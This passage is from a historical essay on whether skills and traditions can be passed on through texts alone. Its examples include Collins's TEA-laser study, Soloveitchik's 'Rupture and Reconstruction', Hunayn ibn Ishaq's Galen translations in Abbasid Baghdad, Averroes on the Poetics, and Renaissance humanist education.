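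Ibn Ridwan's career shows that a man could rise to the top of medicine in Cairo without a famous teacher. It is poor evidence that he had learned to heal, since patients recovered or died for reasons that no one at the time could determine. *Medieval Arabic Medical Autobiography* also notes that the historian Franz Rosenthal found Ibn Ridwan's account of his own life idealised. And he lived in a city full of physicians whom he could watch at work, so even he did not learn from books alone. The outcome of his quarrel with Ibn Butlan is not evidence either way about learning from books, because Ibn Butlan left Egypt in defeat in 1052 after Ibn Ridwan had urged the other physicians to shun him.

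Ibn Butlan's side might have liked a story that Ibn Abi Usaibia heard from a fellow physician. A young man of good family who had fallen on hard times brought verses in praise of Ibn al-Mutran, Saladin's doctor, to his door in Damascus. To help him, Ibn al-Mutran sent him to treat the governor of Sarhad, who had a recurring illness. The young man objected that he knew no medicine, so Ibn al-Mutran wrote out a course of treatment for him to follow exactly. The governor recovered, gave him a thousand dinars and asked him to stay, but the young man said he would have to consult his master first. The story may have been embellished, but it shows a difference between following a treatment and choosing one, which the quarrel had overlooked. Written instructions were enough for this patient because a trained doctor had already decided what was wrong with him and what to give him and when, but they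 would not have prepared the young man to treat the next patient.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

The sociologist Harry Collins wanted to study how a skill passes from one group of people to another. He chose laser building, because it is easy to tell whether a laser works. Gas lasers give more power at higher pressure, but the electric discharge that drives them then tends to collapse into an arc. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") avoids this by sending very short pulses across the gas instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working early in 1968 and announced it two years later, after the project was no longer secret.

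In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He asked each for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by writing to every physics department in the country, going through grant applications, and searching for papers that cited the original work. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

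Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In *Changing Order* (1985), which the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes in *Collins*, Collins firmly concluded that every scientist who copied the laser got a crucial part of the knowledge from personal contact.

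The papers failed for several reasons, and only some of them involve tacit knowledge, so the failures only partly support Polanyi's thesis. One reason was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visitors also met hosts who answered every question but volunteered nothing. An honest author could have written down the information that these scientists withheld.

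The builders also didn't know which details mattered. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One group found the machining impossible. A second filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a third used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. People could write down that banister rail was good enough only after somebody had tried it.

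Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. He didn't yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also admitted that he had picked an unusually suitable field, a new one in which people hadn't learned the relevant tricks as students, and that someone could always reinvent the laser without reading anything. He showed that the papers available in 1971 were not enough for readers who were already physicists, but he could not rule out that a better paper would be.

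One of his smaller findings supports Polanyi more strongly. On two occasions people tried to learn from a man who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and they failed. This middleman could answer questions and rephrase, which is what Plato and Ibn Butlan valued in a teacher. If he was no better than an article, then the important thing is whether a source can do the work, and speech has less advantage over writing than they supposed. But there were only two such failures, and contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success either. One British group made what they took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

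Collins later studied a measurement by Russian physicists, who had reported that sapphire, once set vibrating, loses its energy extraordinarily slowly. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge, and also discusses trust. A physicist who doubts a published figure has little reason to spend months trying to match it, and meeting the people who obtained it may persuade her to keep going. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that retells the sapphire story, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

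A claim in a later book by Collins matters more for lost cultures. According to Taber's (2013) review, he came to think that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to societies rather than to individuals. Individuals draw on it to interpret social situations, which Collins thinks machines can't do. If such knowledge does belong to societies, it is lost when a society dies, and no amount of workshop practice will bring it back.

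### When the book overrules the parent

The historian Haym Soloveitchik described people who had parents, teachers and books, and who began to trust the books over the parents. His *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994) is about Orthodox Jews, above all the haredim, whom outsiders often call ultra-Orthodox. Jewish law covers food, dress, work and rest as well as prayer, and scholars had studied it in writing for well over a thousand years. But he argues that most people in the old communities of Eastern Europe learned it by imitating what they saw at home, in the street and in the synagogue.

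When the written law conflicted with the habits of pious Jews, the habits often prevailed. The law forbids sorting on the Sabbath, and picking the bones out of fish looks much like sorting, yet Jews had eaten fish on the Sabbath for some two thousand years. A late nineteenth-century scholar offered some unpersuasive justifications for the practice, and Soloveitchik doubts that he was unaware of their weakness. The scholar assumed that a good justification had to exist, since otherwise countless devout people had been desecrating the Sabbath without knowing it.

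Soloveitchik's best example of the change is the amount of matzah people eat at the Passover meal. Each person must eat an amount equal to the size of an olive, and for centuries people ate about as much as they had seen their parents eat. In the mid-eighteenth century two famous scholars noticed that the customary measures for solid food didn't fit those for liquids, and concluded that the amount of matzah should roughly double, but nobody changed how much they ate. Around 1940 Rabbi Yeshayahu Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, argued again for about twice the usual amount. Within a decade people gradually began to follow his view, and by the 1990s it was close to obligatory among younger religious Jews.

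Soloveitchik's point that habit is vague helps explain why learning from books makes people stricter. Someone who eats matzah every spring couldn't say what volume he eats, just as someone who puts on a tie every morning couldn't say how many inches wide it is. Texts can settle such questions, but they disagree with one another. A reader who believes that the law is God's will, and can't tell which authority is right, does best to satisfy as many as possible at once. If they require different amounts of matzah, he must eat the largest amount to be safe. Reading another authority can raise that amount but never lower it.

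Soloveitchik adds that words are "pathetically inadequate" for teaching anyone to do something, and gives the example of learning to tie shoelaces from written instructions. The example is less decisive than he makes it sound, since people do learn knots from diagrams. For his argument, he only needs to show that written instructions allow different readings, and that each new reading gives the anxious reader something else to comply with.

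*Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"* (Goldberg, 1997) praised the ambition of Soloveitchik's essay but questioned its evidence and especially its methods. Soloveitchik had left himself open to this criticism by writing that he had uncovered no new facts, and that the value of his interpretation depended on whether readers recognised their own experience in it. He did not survey how much matzah people ate in 1930 or 1990. He also allowed for other causes of strictness, such as a group's wish to distinguish itself from its neighbours, and competition in piety.

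According to The Jewish Press (2022), readers took the essay to describe a move from a "mimetic society to text society", and Soloveitchik insisted from the beginning that they had misunderstood parts of it. The slogan leaves out why people became willing to follow texts over habit. In his own example, the argument for eating more matzah had been in writing for two centuries before people acted on it, so the text alone can't have changed them. They acted after their confidence in habit had weakened. Emigration had taken families away from the places where the old ways seemed inevitable, and the Holocaust had destroyed the communities they might have looked back to. Eleff, in *Response*, likewise stresses that after the Holocaust, memory and imitation could no longer supply the old practices.

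Heirs who work from texts, then, don't always become stricter than their forebears. The Jews Soloveitchik describes still had inherited customs. They could keep a custom that added to the written law, but they almost always had to give up one that was more lenient than the agreed reading of the law. An heir with no customs would be too lenient in some matters and too strict in others. A kosher kitchen, for example, has separate sinks, towels and cupboards for milk and meat. Little of this is in the law, and mothers taught it to their daughters. Someone who rebuilt Jewish life from the legal codes alone would probably do without the second sink and be too strict about the fish.

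## Translators' records from Abbasid Baghdad

Galen thought medical students needed more than books. He told his readers to examine real human bones, and to visit Alexandria if only because the physicians there showed students the bones while teaching them. Iskandar's *An Attempted Reconstruction of the Late Alexandrian Medical Curriculum* translates this advice from an Arabic manuscript. By the time anyone could read it in Arabic, Galen had been dead for more than six hundred years and the school no longer existed. Baghdad's physicians had his books, and some also had teachers who had learned from earlier teachers. Hunayn ibn Ishaq's letter on the translations of Galen is mostly a list, but it mentions enough people, journeys and accidents for a historian to work out roughly what reached Baghdad through books and what came through teachers.

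### One book, several copies

Hunayn first had to find the books. According to Ibn Abi Usaibia, he travelled to the remotest parts of Asia Minor for them. He searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt as far as Alexandria for Galen's *On Demonstration*, a long work on scientific proof, and found only about half of it, in Damascus.

The copies he did find were often bad. At about twenty he translated *On Sects*, Galen's introduction to the rival schools of medicine, into Syriac from a very defective manuscript. In his forties he returned to it at the request of his nephew and pupil Hubaysh. By then he had collected several more Greek copies, and he collated them, comparing them line by line to work out what Galen had most likely written, before correcting his translation. *Hunayn Ibn Ishaq Al-‘Ibadi, Abu Zayd* describes his methods as generally matching the standards of modern philology.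 Collation works because two scribes seldom make the same mistake in the same place, so where one manuscript has a gap or a line of nonsense, another usually has the correct text.

Hunayn's account of a longer book, *On the Method of Healing*, covers nearly every stage of the work, and *Hunayn the Translator* quotes the account in full. Sergius of Resh'ayna had translated the book into Syriac three centuries earlier, and had done the first six of its fourteen treatises while he was still a weak translator. Hunayn's friend Salmawayh, a physician, thought it would be quicker to repair the other eight than to start again. Starting with treatise seven, Salmawayh read the Syriac aloud while Hunayn followed in the Greek and stopped him at every difference. This went so slowly that Salmawayh gave up and asked for a new translation, which Hunayn made. It burned when the ship carrying it to Baghdad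 caught fire.

A few years later Hunayn translated the whole work for another physician. He had several Greek copies of the last eight treatises but only one very poor copy of the first six. Eventually he found a second copy of those six and made what corrections he could, and he wrote that he would collate a third if he found one. Hubaysh turned the finished Syriac into Arabic, and Hunayn checked the last eight treatises.

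Hunayn usually translated from Greek into Syriac and then from Syriac into Arabic. The Syriac versions were for Christian physicians, who already had technical terms for most of what Galen discussed, and the Arabic ones were for Muslim doctors, collectors and patrons. Of the 129 books in the letter, Hunayn translated about ninety into Syriac and about forty into Arabic, including some into both. Hubaysh made some thirty-five Arabic versions from Syriac, and Hunayn doesn't credit him with any translation from Greek in the letter. Many Arabic readers therefore read Galen in a translation of a translation.

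Muhammad ibn Musa, who had ordered many of the Arabic versions, took precautions against this. He read through Hubaysh's Arabic text of one book while a third translator, Istafan ibn Basil, translated aloud from a Greek manuscript directly into Arabic. Istafan suggested changes wherever the two versions disagreed.

Sometimes Hunayn had to repair the Greek text before he could translate it. In *Case Notes and Clinicians*, Pormann (2008) translates Hunayn's note on Galen's commentary on the second book of the *Epidemics*, a collection of Greek case histories attributed to Hippocrates. Hunayn's only copy lacked one part and was full of mistakes and gaps. He restored it as well as he could, translated it into Syriac and then Arabic, and later lost the restored Greek text with the rest of his library. Almost none of Galen's commentary on that book now survives in Greek, so readers have to use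 Hunayn's Arabic translation.

The letter has weaknesses as evidence. Hunayn says he compiled it after losing his library, and he contradicts himself in it. He says Greek copies of *On the Method of Healing* are scarce because the school of Alexandria did not read it, but a few lines later he includes it among the books the school read. He also stood to gain from calling other men's translations poor. Four centuries later, however, Ibn Abi Usaibia compared Hunayn's versions of some of Galen's books with those that had come down through Sergius, and thought the difference was like that between a fluent speaker and a stutterer. He was judging the Arabic, so his opinion doesn't show that Hunayn's versions were more accurate.

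### Schools, teachers and a pedigree

Hunayn wrote that the students of Alexandria met every day to read and understand one of Galen's main books, just as his fellow Christians did in his own time at places they called "schools". So the Syriac-speaking Christians, the community of most of Baghdad's translators, had kept up the practice of reading Galen together. Ibn Hindu, an eleventh-century physician, thought Alexandria had settled on sixteen of Galen's books because they "require a tutor and commentator", and a student who had mastered them could read the others without help. On this view, students needed a teacher only at the start, and studying the sixteen books with a tutor would have given them the capacity to learn from books that Popper's proviso requires.

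Hunayn began in a class, reading *On Sects* under the court physician Yuhanna ibn Masawayh. He asked so many questions that Yuhanna lost his temper and threw him out. A courtier named Yusuf ibn Ibrahim told Ibn Abi Usaibia's source that he next saw Hunayn more than two years later, pacing in a friend's house and reciting Homer. A Byzantine slave of the caliph Harun al-Rashid had brought this friend up to read Greek. Parts of the story are suspiciously neat. Yuhanna later admires an anonymous translation, declares that only the Holy Ghost could have helped to make it, and then learns that it is Hunayn's. But the story is a reminder that millions of people across the Byzantine border still spoke Greek in the ninth century, and that some had ended up in Baghdad.

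These teachers passed on the Greek language, the medical vocabulary and the habit of studying Galen together. They seem to have passed on much less of his work with a knife. In 836 a caliph's servant brought Yuhanna a large male ape from Nubia, with orders to mate it with Yuhanna's pet female. Yuhanna protested that he was keeping her to dissect, so that he could write a book about it as Galen had. He evidently got the idea from reading Galen, not from watching a teacher. Yusuf adds that the book pleased even Yuhanna's enemies, but he doesn't mention whether Yuhanna found anything in the ape that Galen had not.

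The philosopher al-Farabi (d. 950) claimed that an unbroken chain of teachers had passed down philosophy to his own time. In his account, the teaching survived at Alexandria until after the coming of Islam and then moved to Antioch, where eventually only one teacher was left. That teacher had two pupils, one from Harran, in what is now Turkey, and one from Marw, in Central Asia, who left with the books. Each taught two more, and from them the line continued to Baghdad and to Yuhanna ibn Haylan, with whom al-Farabi read Aristotle's logic. In the story of Hillel, this kind of pedigree persuaded the court.

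In a 1999 article, Gutas compared al-Farabi's story with other medieval versions and argued that they were polemical history and poor evidence that a school had ever moved from city to city. In the story, Christian bishops restrict the teaching of logic because they fear it will harm the faith, and the restriction ends under Islam, so the story favors al-Farabi's own religion. Al-Farabi could vouch for his own teacher, and perhaps for his teacher's teacher, but not for what happened at Antioch two centuries before. Even if every link in the chain of teachers is real, the bishops had allowed only the first part of logic to be taught openly. By al-Farabi's own account, then, the theory of scientific proof, which he valued most, had been taught by far fewer people than the elementary parts.

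### What the customers ordered

One explanation for why people paid for the translations comes from Ibn Abi Usaibia, who passes on the story that Aristotle appeared to the caliph al-Ma'mun in a dream and told him that the good is whatever reason holds to be good. He calls the dream one of the decisive causes of the translations, but it can't have been the first, because translators had already been at work for some sixty years when al-Ma'mun came to power in 813.

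Gutas, in *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture* (1998), looked for the causes of the translations in politics and the needs of Baghdad society. The early Abbasids had won power by revolt, and astrologers could say that the stars had ordained it. Government secretaries needed arithmetic and surveying. Physicians wanted Galen, and Muslims who had to argue about religion with learned Christians wanted Aristotle's manual of debate. Each new subject created a demand for the theory behind it, and so for more books. The caliphs also competed with Byzantium and, as Adamson summarises the case in *Arabic translators did far more than just preserve Greek philosophy*, wanted to show that they could carry on Greek culture better than their Greek-speaking Christian neighbours.

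Hunayn's letter describes a private trade in which one customer after another orders a particular book. It never mentions the House of Wisdom, where popular accounts place the translators and which they describe as a sort of academy housed by the caliph. Gutas took the House of Wisdom to have been a palace library, and found no report of anyone translating a Greek book there. Ibn Abi Usaibia does say that its administrator went on al-Ma'mun's mission to Byzantium to choose manuscripts, and that the caliph ordered the members of the mission to translate what they brought back. This connects one of the library's officials with the translation work, but doesn't show that the library was an academy.

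Two stories about the translators' pay are often repeated. One is that al-Ma'mun paid Hunayn the weight of his books in gold. Ibn Abi Usaibia gives this only as a report, and Hunayn was no older than about twenty-five when al-Ma'mun died. Ibn Abi Usaibia had also seen books by Hunayn's copyist, who wrote in large letters with wide spaces on thick paper, and their weight may have prompted the story. The other is that the best translators earned five hundred dinars a month. Qatar Digital Library's *Scientific Translators and Powerful Patrons* repeats this, but according to Ibn Abi Usaibia, Muhammad ibn Musa and his two brothers spent that amount on a whole group, including Hunayn, Hubaysh, the mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra "and others". Split evenly among five people, it would still have been a large income of a hundred dinars each, or roughly 425 grams of gold, a month.

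The translators worked to order, and according to Gutas they translated almost every available secular Greek book that was neither literature nor history. Adamson reckons that a reader of Arabic in tenth-century Baghdad had about as much of Aristotle as a reader of English has today. But the translators left out Sophocles and Thucydides. They were able to read Greek poetry, if the story that Hunayn knew some of it by heart is true. However, readers of Arabic already had a great poetic tradition, and histories of Athens's wars were no use to an astrologer or a doctor.

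### Tragedy without a theatre

One result of this selection appears in a commentary on Aristotle's *Poetics* by Averroes (1126–1198), a judge and philosopher in Muslim Spain. The *Poetics* is largely about tragedy, and Averroes had almost certainly never seen or read a play. He used an Arabic translation by Abu Bishr Matta, a Christian logician in Baghdad who knew no Greek and had worked from a Syriac version. Matta had translated "tragedy" as praise and "comedy" as satire or blame. Both were familiar kinds of Arabic poem, one for flattering a patron and the other for mocking an enemy, so Averroes wrote that every poem is either praise or blame.

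Averroes's reading of tragedy as praise and comedy as satire was reasonable on the evidence he had. Aristotle says that tragedy represents people as better than they are and comedy as worse, and he traces the two back to early songs of praise and early lampoons. Averroes had more trouble with whatever depends on a stage. Aristotle counts spectacle, meaning what the audience sees, among the six parts of a tragedy. The Arabic word for it, *nazar*, can mean either looking or considering. Averroes took it to mean considering, and explained this part of a praise poem as an argument that a belief is correct. He did much better with Aristotle's remark that suffering moves us most when it happens between people who love each other, which he illustrated with God's command that Abraham sacrifice his son.

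Averroes misunderstood the *Poetics* where Aristotle had taken something for granted. Aristotle mentions actors, and records that Aeschylus raised their number from one to two, but he never explains what acting on a stage is, because his Greek readers knew. Hunayn's method would not have helped, since a dozen perfect manuscripts would all have lacked the explanation. A single play in Arabic might have corrected Averroes, since a script shows different people speaking in turn, but the translators' customers had not wanted one.

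The *Theology of Aristotle* misled its readers in another way. It came from the circle of al-Kindi, a Muslim philosopher well connected at court, who supervised Christian translators and may not have known much Greek. Adamson describes their version of Plotinus as a free paraphrase with added material. Plotinus had taught that everything comes from a supreme, utterly simple first principle, and the Arabic version turns this principle into the Creator whom Jews, Christians and Muslims worship. An old note on the text records that al-Kindi "corrected" it. Adamson suggests that this circle judged a translation by whether it conveyed the truth, and not only by its faithfulness to the author.

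Once the *Theology* had Aristotle's name on it, readers had to reconcile it with his other works. A treatise attributed to al-Farabi relied on it to argue that Plato and Aristotle agreed. The *Theology* made that much easier because a Platonist had written it. Avicenna, the eleventh-century philosopher, remarked in a letter that the book was somewhat suspect. As far as anyone knows, he couldn't read Greek, so his suspicion must have come from comparing it with Aristotle's other works in Arabic. He did not discover who had written it, but a reader with enough other books to compare can notice that one doesn't fit, even without anyone to ask about its origin.

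### Logic at third hand

In 932 Matta defended his subject before a vizier in Baghdad against the grammarian Abu Sa'id al-Sirafi. Al-Sirafi won, and much of the record comes from him, because the essayist al-Tawhidi later wrote up the debate partly from al-Sirafi's own account.

Matta began by claiming that logic is a tool for distinguishing sound speech from unsound, as a pair of scales distinguishes heavy from light. Al-Sirafi answered that scales show how much a piece of metal weighs but not whether it is gold or brass. He added that a Greek had devised logic out of the Greek language and its conventions, and asked why Turks, Indians, Persians or Arabs should accept it as their judge. Matta replied that logic deals with meanings, which are the same for everyone, as four and four make eight in every nation. Al-Sirafi said that if all questions were as clear as that one, nobody would disagree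 about them.

Al-Sirafi then said that Matta was really inviting people to learn Greek, a language that Matta himself didn't know and whose speakers had died out. The ideas had passed from Greek into Syriac and from Syriac into Arabic, and could have changed both times. Matta insisted that the translations had kept the meaning. Al-Sirafi asked him to explain the uses of the Arabic word for "and", and Matta could not. He also asked about two sentences, "Zayd is the best of the brothers" and "Zayd is the best of his brothers". Matta accepted both, but the second is wrong because Zayd isn't one of his own brothers. Al-Sirafi, a grammarian, had caught a mistake about who belongs to a class, which is a matter of logic, without using Aristotle's work.

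Al-Sirafi was mistaken about Greek, which Hunayn had learned a century before and the Byzantines still spoke. But Matta could not check his Syriac text against the original, and he had given al-Sirafi no reason to trust it. How much this matters depends on what the text is about. A reader of Arabic can test the pattern "every A is B, every B is C, so every A is C" by looking for a counterexample. Once she is convinced that there isn't one, it doesn't matter to her whether Aristotle or a careless Syrian monk wrote the sentence. Matta could have pointed out that much of formal logic can be checked this way.

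Much of Aristotle can't be checked by looking for counterexamples. Adamson gives the example of *eidos*, which Aristotle uses both for the form of a thing, as opposed to its matter, and for a species, such as human beings. Arabic has a separate word for each, so the translator had to choose every time the word came up. If he chose wrongly, his readers got a grammatical and perhaps plausible sentence about the wrong subject. Al-Sirafi's objection is strong here and stronger still for the *Poetics*, which Matta mistranslated.

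Al-Farabi, who was in Baghdad at about this time, is said to have taught logic to a leading grammarian in exchange for lessons in grammar. He later described logic as giving the rules that all languages share, while each grammar gives the rules of one. Unlike Matta, he had learned the grammar, but his position was roughly the same.

### Keeping Galen and correcting him

In 1987, A. I. Sabra described the Abbasids' adoption of Greek science as *appropriation*, which means taking over foreign learning for one's own purposes and changing it in the process. He was objecting to the older view among historians, who credited Baghdad with preserving Greek science until Europe was ready to recover it. He thought even "reception" was too passive a word, since the Abbasids had sought out Greek books themselves. Gutas's account of the customers supports him, and so does Vagelpohl, who treats the Arabic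 translations as literary works in their own right because they often contain arguments for ideas that are not in the Greek.

Sabra is right about the motives, but a translator can both preserve a text and take it over if readers can tell which parts are his. *Hunayn the Translator* gives an example from Galen's anatomy of the eye. Galen writes of a "surface" behind the lens and says that neither of its sides is soft. Hunayn explains in a note that this is not the surface of the geometers, which has no thickness and so couldn't have two such sides. Galen is using the word as ordinary people do, for the visible part of a thing, and he calls the same tissue a "body" in another passage, which Hunayn has marked with a matching sign. The note opens with "Hunayn said", so anyone who wants only Galen can skip it. Readers of the *Theology* could not skip the additions of al-Kindi's circle in this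 way.

Most changes fall between these two. *Bringing out the text's meaning* reports that translations from Hunayn's workshop tend to be longer than their Greek sources. In one of them, the translator repeatedly defines epidemic disease, perhaps to drill the definition into his readers. Galen did not write it at those points, but the definition goes back to him. If he had defined an epidemic differently, the Arabic would be different too, so the longer text still counts as inherited rather than invented. Hunayn's collations would also make no sense unless he cared what Galen had written.

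These books may not have been enough to teach someone to practise medicine. According to a treatise that Ibn Abi Usaibia attributes to Hunayn, jealous colleagues said that he translated medical books but was no physician, just as a blacksmith can forge a beautiful sword without being a swordsman. The comparison is fair in general, but it was unfair to Hunayn if, as the treatise claims, those same colleagues consulted him when they were seriously ill.

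Al-Razi (d. about 925), who ran hospitals in his native Rayy and in Baghdad, is a better person to judge by. He had his students record the course of patients' illnesses, as the *Epidemics* does, and Pormann traces the theoretical framework for some of al-Razi's most innovative research to Galen's commentary. In his notes, al-Razi describes a test of bloodletting. When patients showed the early signs of a dangerous inflammation of the brain, he bled one group and deliberately left another unbled, to find out whether bleeding prevented the disease. He reports that everyone in the second group developed it. He gives no numbers and doesn't explain how he chose who went into which group, and no doctor now would accept his conclusion. Still, he found a way to test on his patients a question that the books had left uncertain, which is about as much as one could ask on the practice test.

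Baghdad's physicians used Galen to improve and reorganise a medical practice that already existed around them, much as Ibn Ridwan did later in Cairo, so their work doesn't prove that text alone can transmit medical practice. Al-Razi learned in hospitals, among people who were already treating the sick, and said that a physician needs both books and experience. Drama is closer to a case of transmission by text alone, because its readers, including Averroes when he wrote his commentary on Aristotle's Poetics, had only a text about the practice and nobody who practised it.

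Baghdad had the Syriac schools and a few teachers of Greek, but its Muslim patrons could not claim Greek descent, and most did not know the language. They don't seem to have minded. Some of them argued that the Byzantines, who had both the descent and the language, had forfeited the inheritance by neglecting it. This argument puts the commitment test above the lineage test. It is a natural argument for heirs who lack the lineage, and it also suited an empire that was often at war with Byzantium.

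Commitment to the ancients could be stupid. Yuhanna's brother Mikha'il, another court physician, used only what the ancients had known. When asked about bananas, he said he had found no mention of them in the old books and so would neither eat nor recommend them. Al-Ma'mun thought very highly of him. Al-Razi, by contrast, wrote *Doubts about Galen*, and defended it in the preface by saying that Galen had criticised his own predecessors and despised people who accepted a teacher's word without proof. Al-Razi held himself to Galen's standards of argument, and so he had to say where Galen was wrong. MacIntyre would have counted al-Razi as a member of the tradition, but probably not Mikha'il.

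In one story about Hunayn, a caliph asked him for a poison to kill an enemy. When Hunayn refused, the caliph imprisoned him in a fortress for a year and then threatened him with death. Hunayn answered that his religion forbade it, and so did his profession, because physicians swear never to give a deadly drug. The caliph said he had only been testing him. The story may well be a pious invention, but the oath was a real Greek one. In the original, the physician swears by Apollo, Asclepius and all the gods and goddesses. In the Arabic version, he swears by God, the lord of life and death, and by God's holy ones, male and female, but still also by Asclepius.

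## Letters and outcomes from the Renaissance

Baghdad's physicians read Galen for medicine and also adopted some of an ancient doctor's ethics. The Italian humanists, who were scholars of ancient literature, were mainly interested in the ethics. They expected people who read Cicero and Livy to adopt their values and act on them. Some of the humanists' pupils went on to govern cities and fight wars, and their conduct tested that expectation.

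### Letters to a dead man

In 1345 Petrarch found a manuscript of Cicero's letters in the cathedral library at Verona. Until then he had known Cicero mostly from the speeches and philosophical works, which Cicero wrote for the public. In the private letters to his friend Atticus, Cicero worries, grumbles, and praises people whom he abuses a few pages later. On 16 June Petrarch wrote a reply to Cicero, the first of two letters to him that Petrarch included in his *Familiar Letters*.

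Petrarch introduced himself as one of Cicero's successors, who loved him, and then scolded him. He asked why an old man who could have lived quietly with his books had quarrelled with Mark Antony after admitting that the republic was past saving. He also asked why, if Cicero had done it for liberty, he was so friendly with Octavian, the future emperor Augustus. Petrarch took the second charge from Brutus, whose correspondence with Cicero was in the same manuscript. He compared Cicero to a traveller at night whose torch shows other people the path on which he has fallen, and asked what good it does to talk about virtue all the time and ignore one's own advice.

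Petrarch does well here on the commitment test, because he treats Cicero's teaching as binding on everyone, including Cicero. But he also chose which teaching counted. He recommended growing old in the country and thinking about eternity, and he could quote Cicero in support. Cicero had also written, in a passage medieval readers knew well, that those who serve their country have a place in heaven. In 1394 a young scholar, Pier Paolo Vergerio, wrote a reply to Petrarch in Cicero's name, defending a philosophy practised in cities for the common good. Both men felt bound by Cicero, but they drew from much the same books opposite conclusions about what he required.

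Petrarch wrote again in December to make peace. He now separated the man from the work, writing that Cicero had lived "like a mere man, but spoke like an orator, wrote like a philosopher". He credited Cicero with whatever skill modern writers of Latin had. He also reported that several of Cicero's books, including the *Republic*, had vanished, and that others had survived so badly damaged that he thought it would have been better to lose them altogether. He suspected that people were too busy making money to look after them.

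Petrarch gave another explanation a few years later, in a 1351 *Letter to Lapo de Castiglionchio*. He apologised for keeping a borrowed Cicero for more than four years, and blamed the shortage of copyists who could understand such work. He wrote that copyists stop reproducing a book that is a little hard, so fewer people can understand it, and it falls into neglect and eventually perishes. Popper imagined libraries that outlast a civilisation's practical skills. If Petrarch was right, a library of handwritten books needs skilled readers to survive, and the loss of readers and the loss of books make each other worse.

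Petrarch learned Latin at school from people who had learned it at school, and he was able to build on that by reading. Reading alone taught him almost no Greek. When a Byzantine envoy sent him a manuscript of Homer, Petrarch thanked him by saying that Homer was dumb to him, or rather that he was deaf to Homer. Florentines learned to read Greek after Chrysoloras began teaching there in 1397. He stayed only about three years, but his pupils included Vergerio and Leonardo Bruni, who went on to translate Plato and Aristotle. Other Byzantine teachers followed, both before and after Constantinople fell to the Ottomans in 1453. Universities already had much of Aristotle and Galen in Latin, partly by way of Arabic, but anyone who wanted to read Plato or Homer in the original depended on a short line of teachers and pupils that began with a handful of Greeks.

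A famous description of reading from this period appears in *Letter from Niccolò Machiavelli to Francesco Vettori*, dated 10 December 1513. Machiavelli had worked for the Florentine republic as a secretary and envoy. After the Medici family returned to power, they dismissed him and then tortured him on suspicion of joining a plot against them. The letter describes a typical day on his farm. He has been snaring thrushes and arguing with neighbours over firewood. In the afternoon he plays cards at the inn with a butcher and a miller, and people in the next village can hear them shouting over a penny.

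Machiavelli writes that in the evening he takes off his muddy clothes, puts on court dress and goes into his study, where the ancients receive him with affection. He is not ashamed "to ask them the reason for their actions", and they kindly answer. For four hours he forgets poverty and isn't afraid of death. He has written down what he learned from these conversations in a little work on princedoms, which we know as *The Prince*.

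Socrates had complained that when a reader questions a text, it only repeats itself. Machiavelli can't have got any answer from Livy that wasn't on the page, but he could put the same question to one author after another. He also didn't depend on books alone to learn politics, since he had spent fifteen years, as he told Vettori, studying "the art of the state". Vettori was Florence's ambassador in Rome, and Machiavelli wrote to him partly because he wanted the Medici to employ him, even if they began by making him roll a stone. The letter is therefore better evidence of how a humanist thought one ought to read than of how Machiavelli spent his evenings.

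### Raising princes on Livy

Petrarch hoped that ancient books could give Italy better rulers. The historian Ada Palmer, whose book *Inventing the Renaissance* covers this history at length, explained his reasoning in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. After Petrarch survived the Black Death, two friends who had also survived set out to visit him, and bandits killed one of them. He blamed Italy's rulers, who cared more about their families than about their cities. In Livy he read about an early Brutus, one of Rome's first consuls, who had his own sons executed for plotting against the republic. Petrarch thought that if Italians collected the books such Romans had grown up with and raised their own princes on them, those princes might become rulers like Brutus.

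As Palmer tells it, the plan was to give the young what Cicero and Brutus had read, including Plato. This plan was flawed from the start. Cicero did read Plato, but the Brutus who put the republic before his sons was consul around 509 BC, some eighty years before Plato was born, so he must have learned to do so from something else.

James Hankins, a historian at Harvard, argues in *Virtue Politics* (2019) that this programme of reform was what united the humanists. Earlier historians had identified humanism with a literary style or with republican liberty. Hankins thinks the humanists cared more about the character of a city's rulers than about its constitution, and hoped a liberal education would make those rulers just, prudent and modest. According to a 2023 review in The New York Review of Books, he tests the thesis in his next book by studying Francesco Patrizi of Siena (1413–1494), whom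 he considers highly representative. Patrizi wanted the state to pay for education and everyone to be literate in Latin. Future statesmen would go on to study grammar, mathematics, music and eloquence, then poetry and moral philosophy. He believed that a prince who saw enough historical examples of virtue was bound to become virtuous.

Patrizi also wanted safeguards. In his ideal republic, citizens put themselves forward, a lottery gives them minor offices, and the senate then promotes those who have done well to major offices for life. This procedure would make little sense if the education always worked. His own career does little to recommend that education either. Siena exiled him in 1457 over a failed coup. He later governed the town of Foligno for the pope, until its people rose against papal rule, and he survived because he had gone to Nocera for the summer. Poggio Bracciolini, who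 had done as much as anyone to recover the ancient books, thought that no amount of literature could restrain people who were hungry for power.

Palmer thinks the plan failed by its own standards. The first generations of princes studied Latin, Greek, Cicero and Plato, then fought bigger and nastier wars than their grandfathers had. Her chief example is Cesare Borgia, the son of Pope Alexander VI, who received the full education as a child and later conquered much of central Italy. He forgave a group of his captains who had plotted against him, invited them to a banquet at Senigallia, and had them killed.

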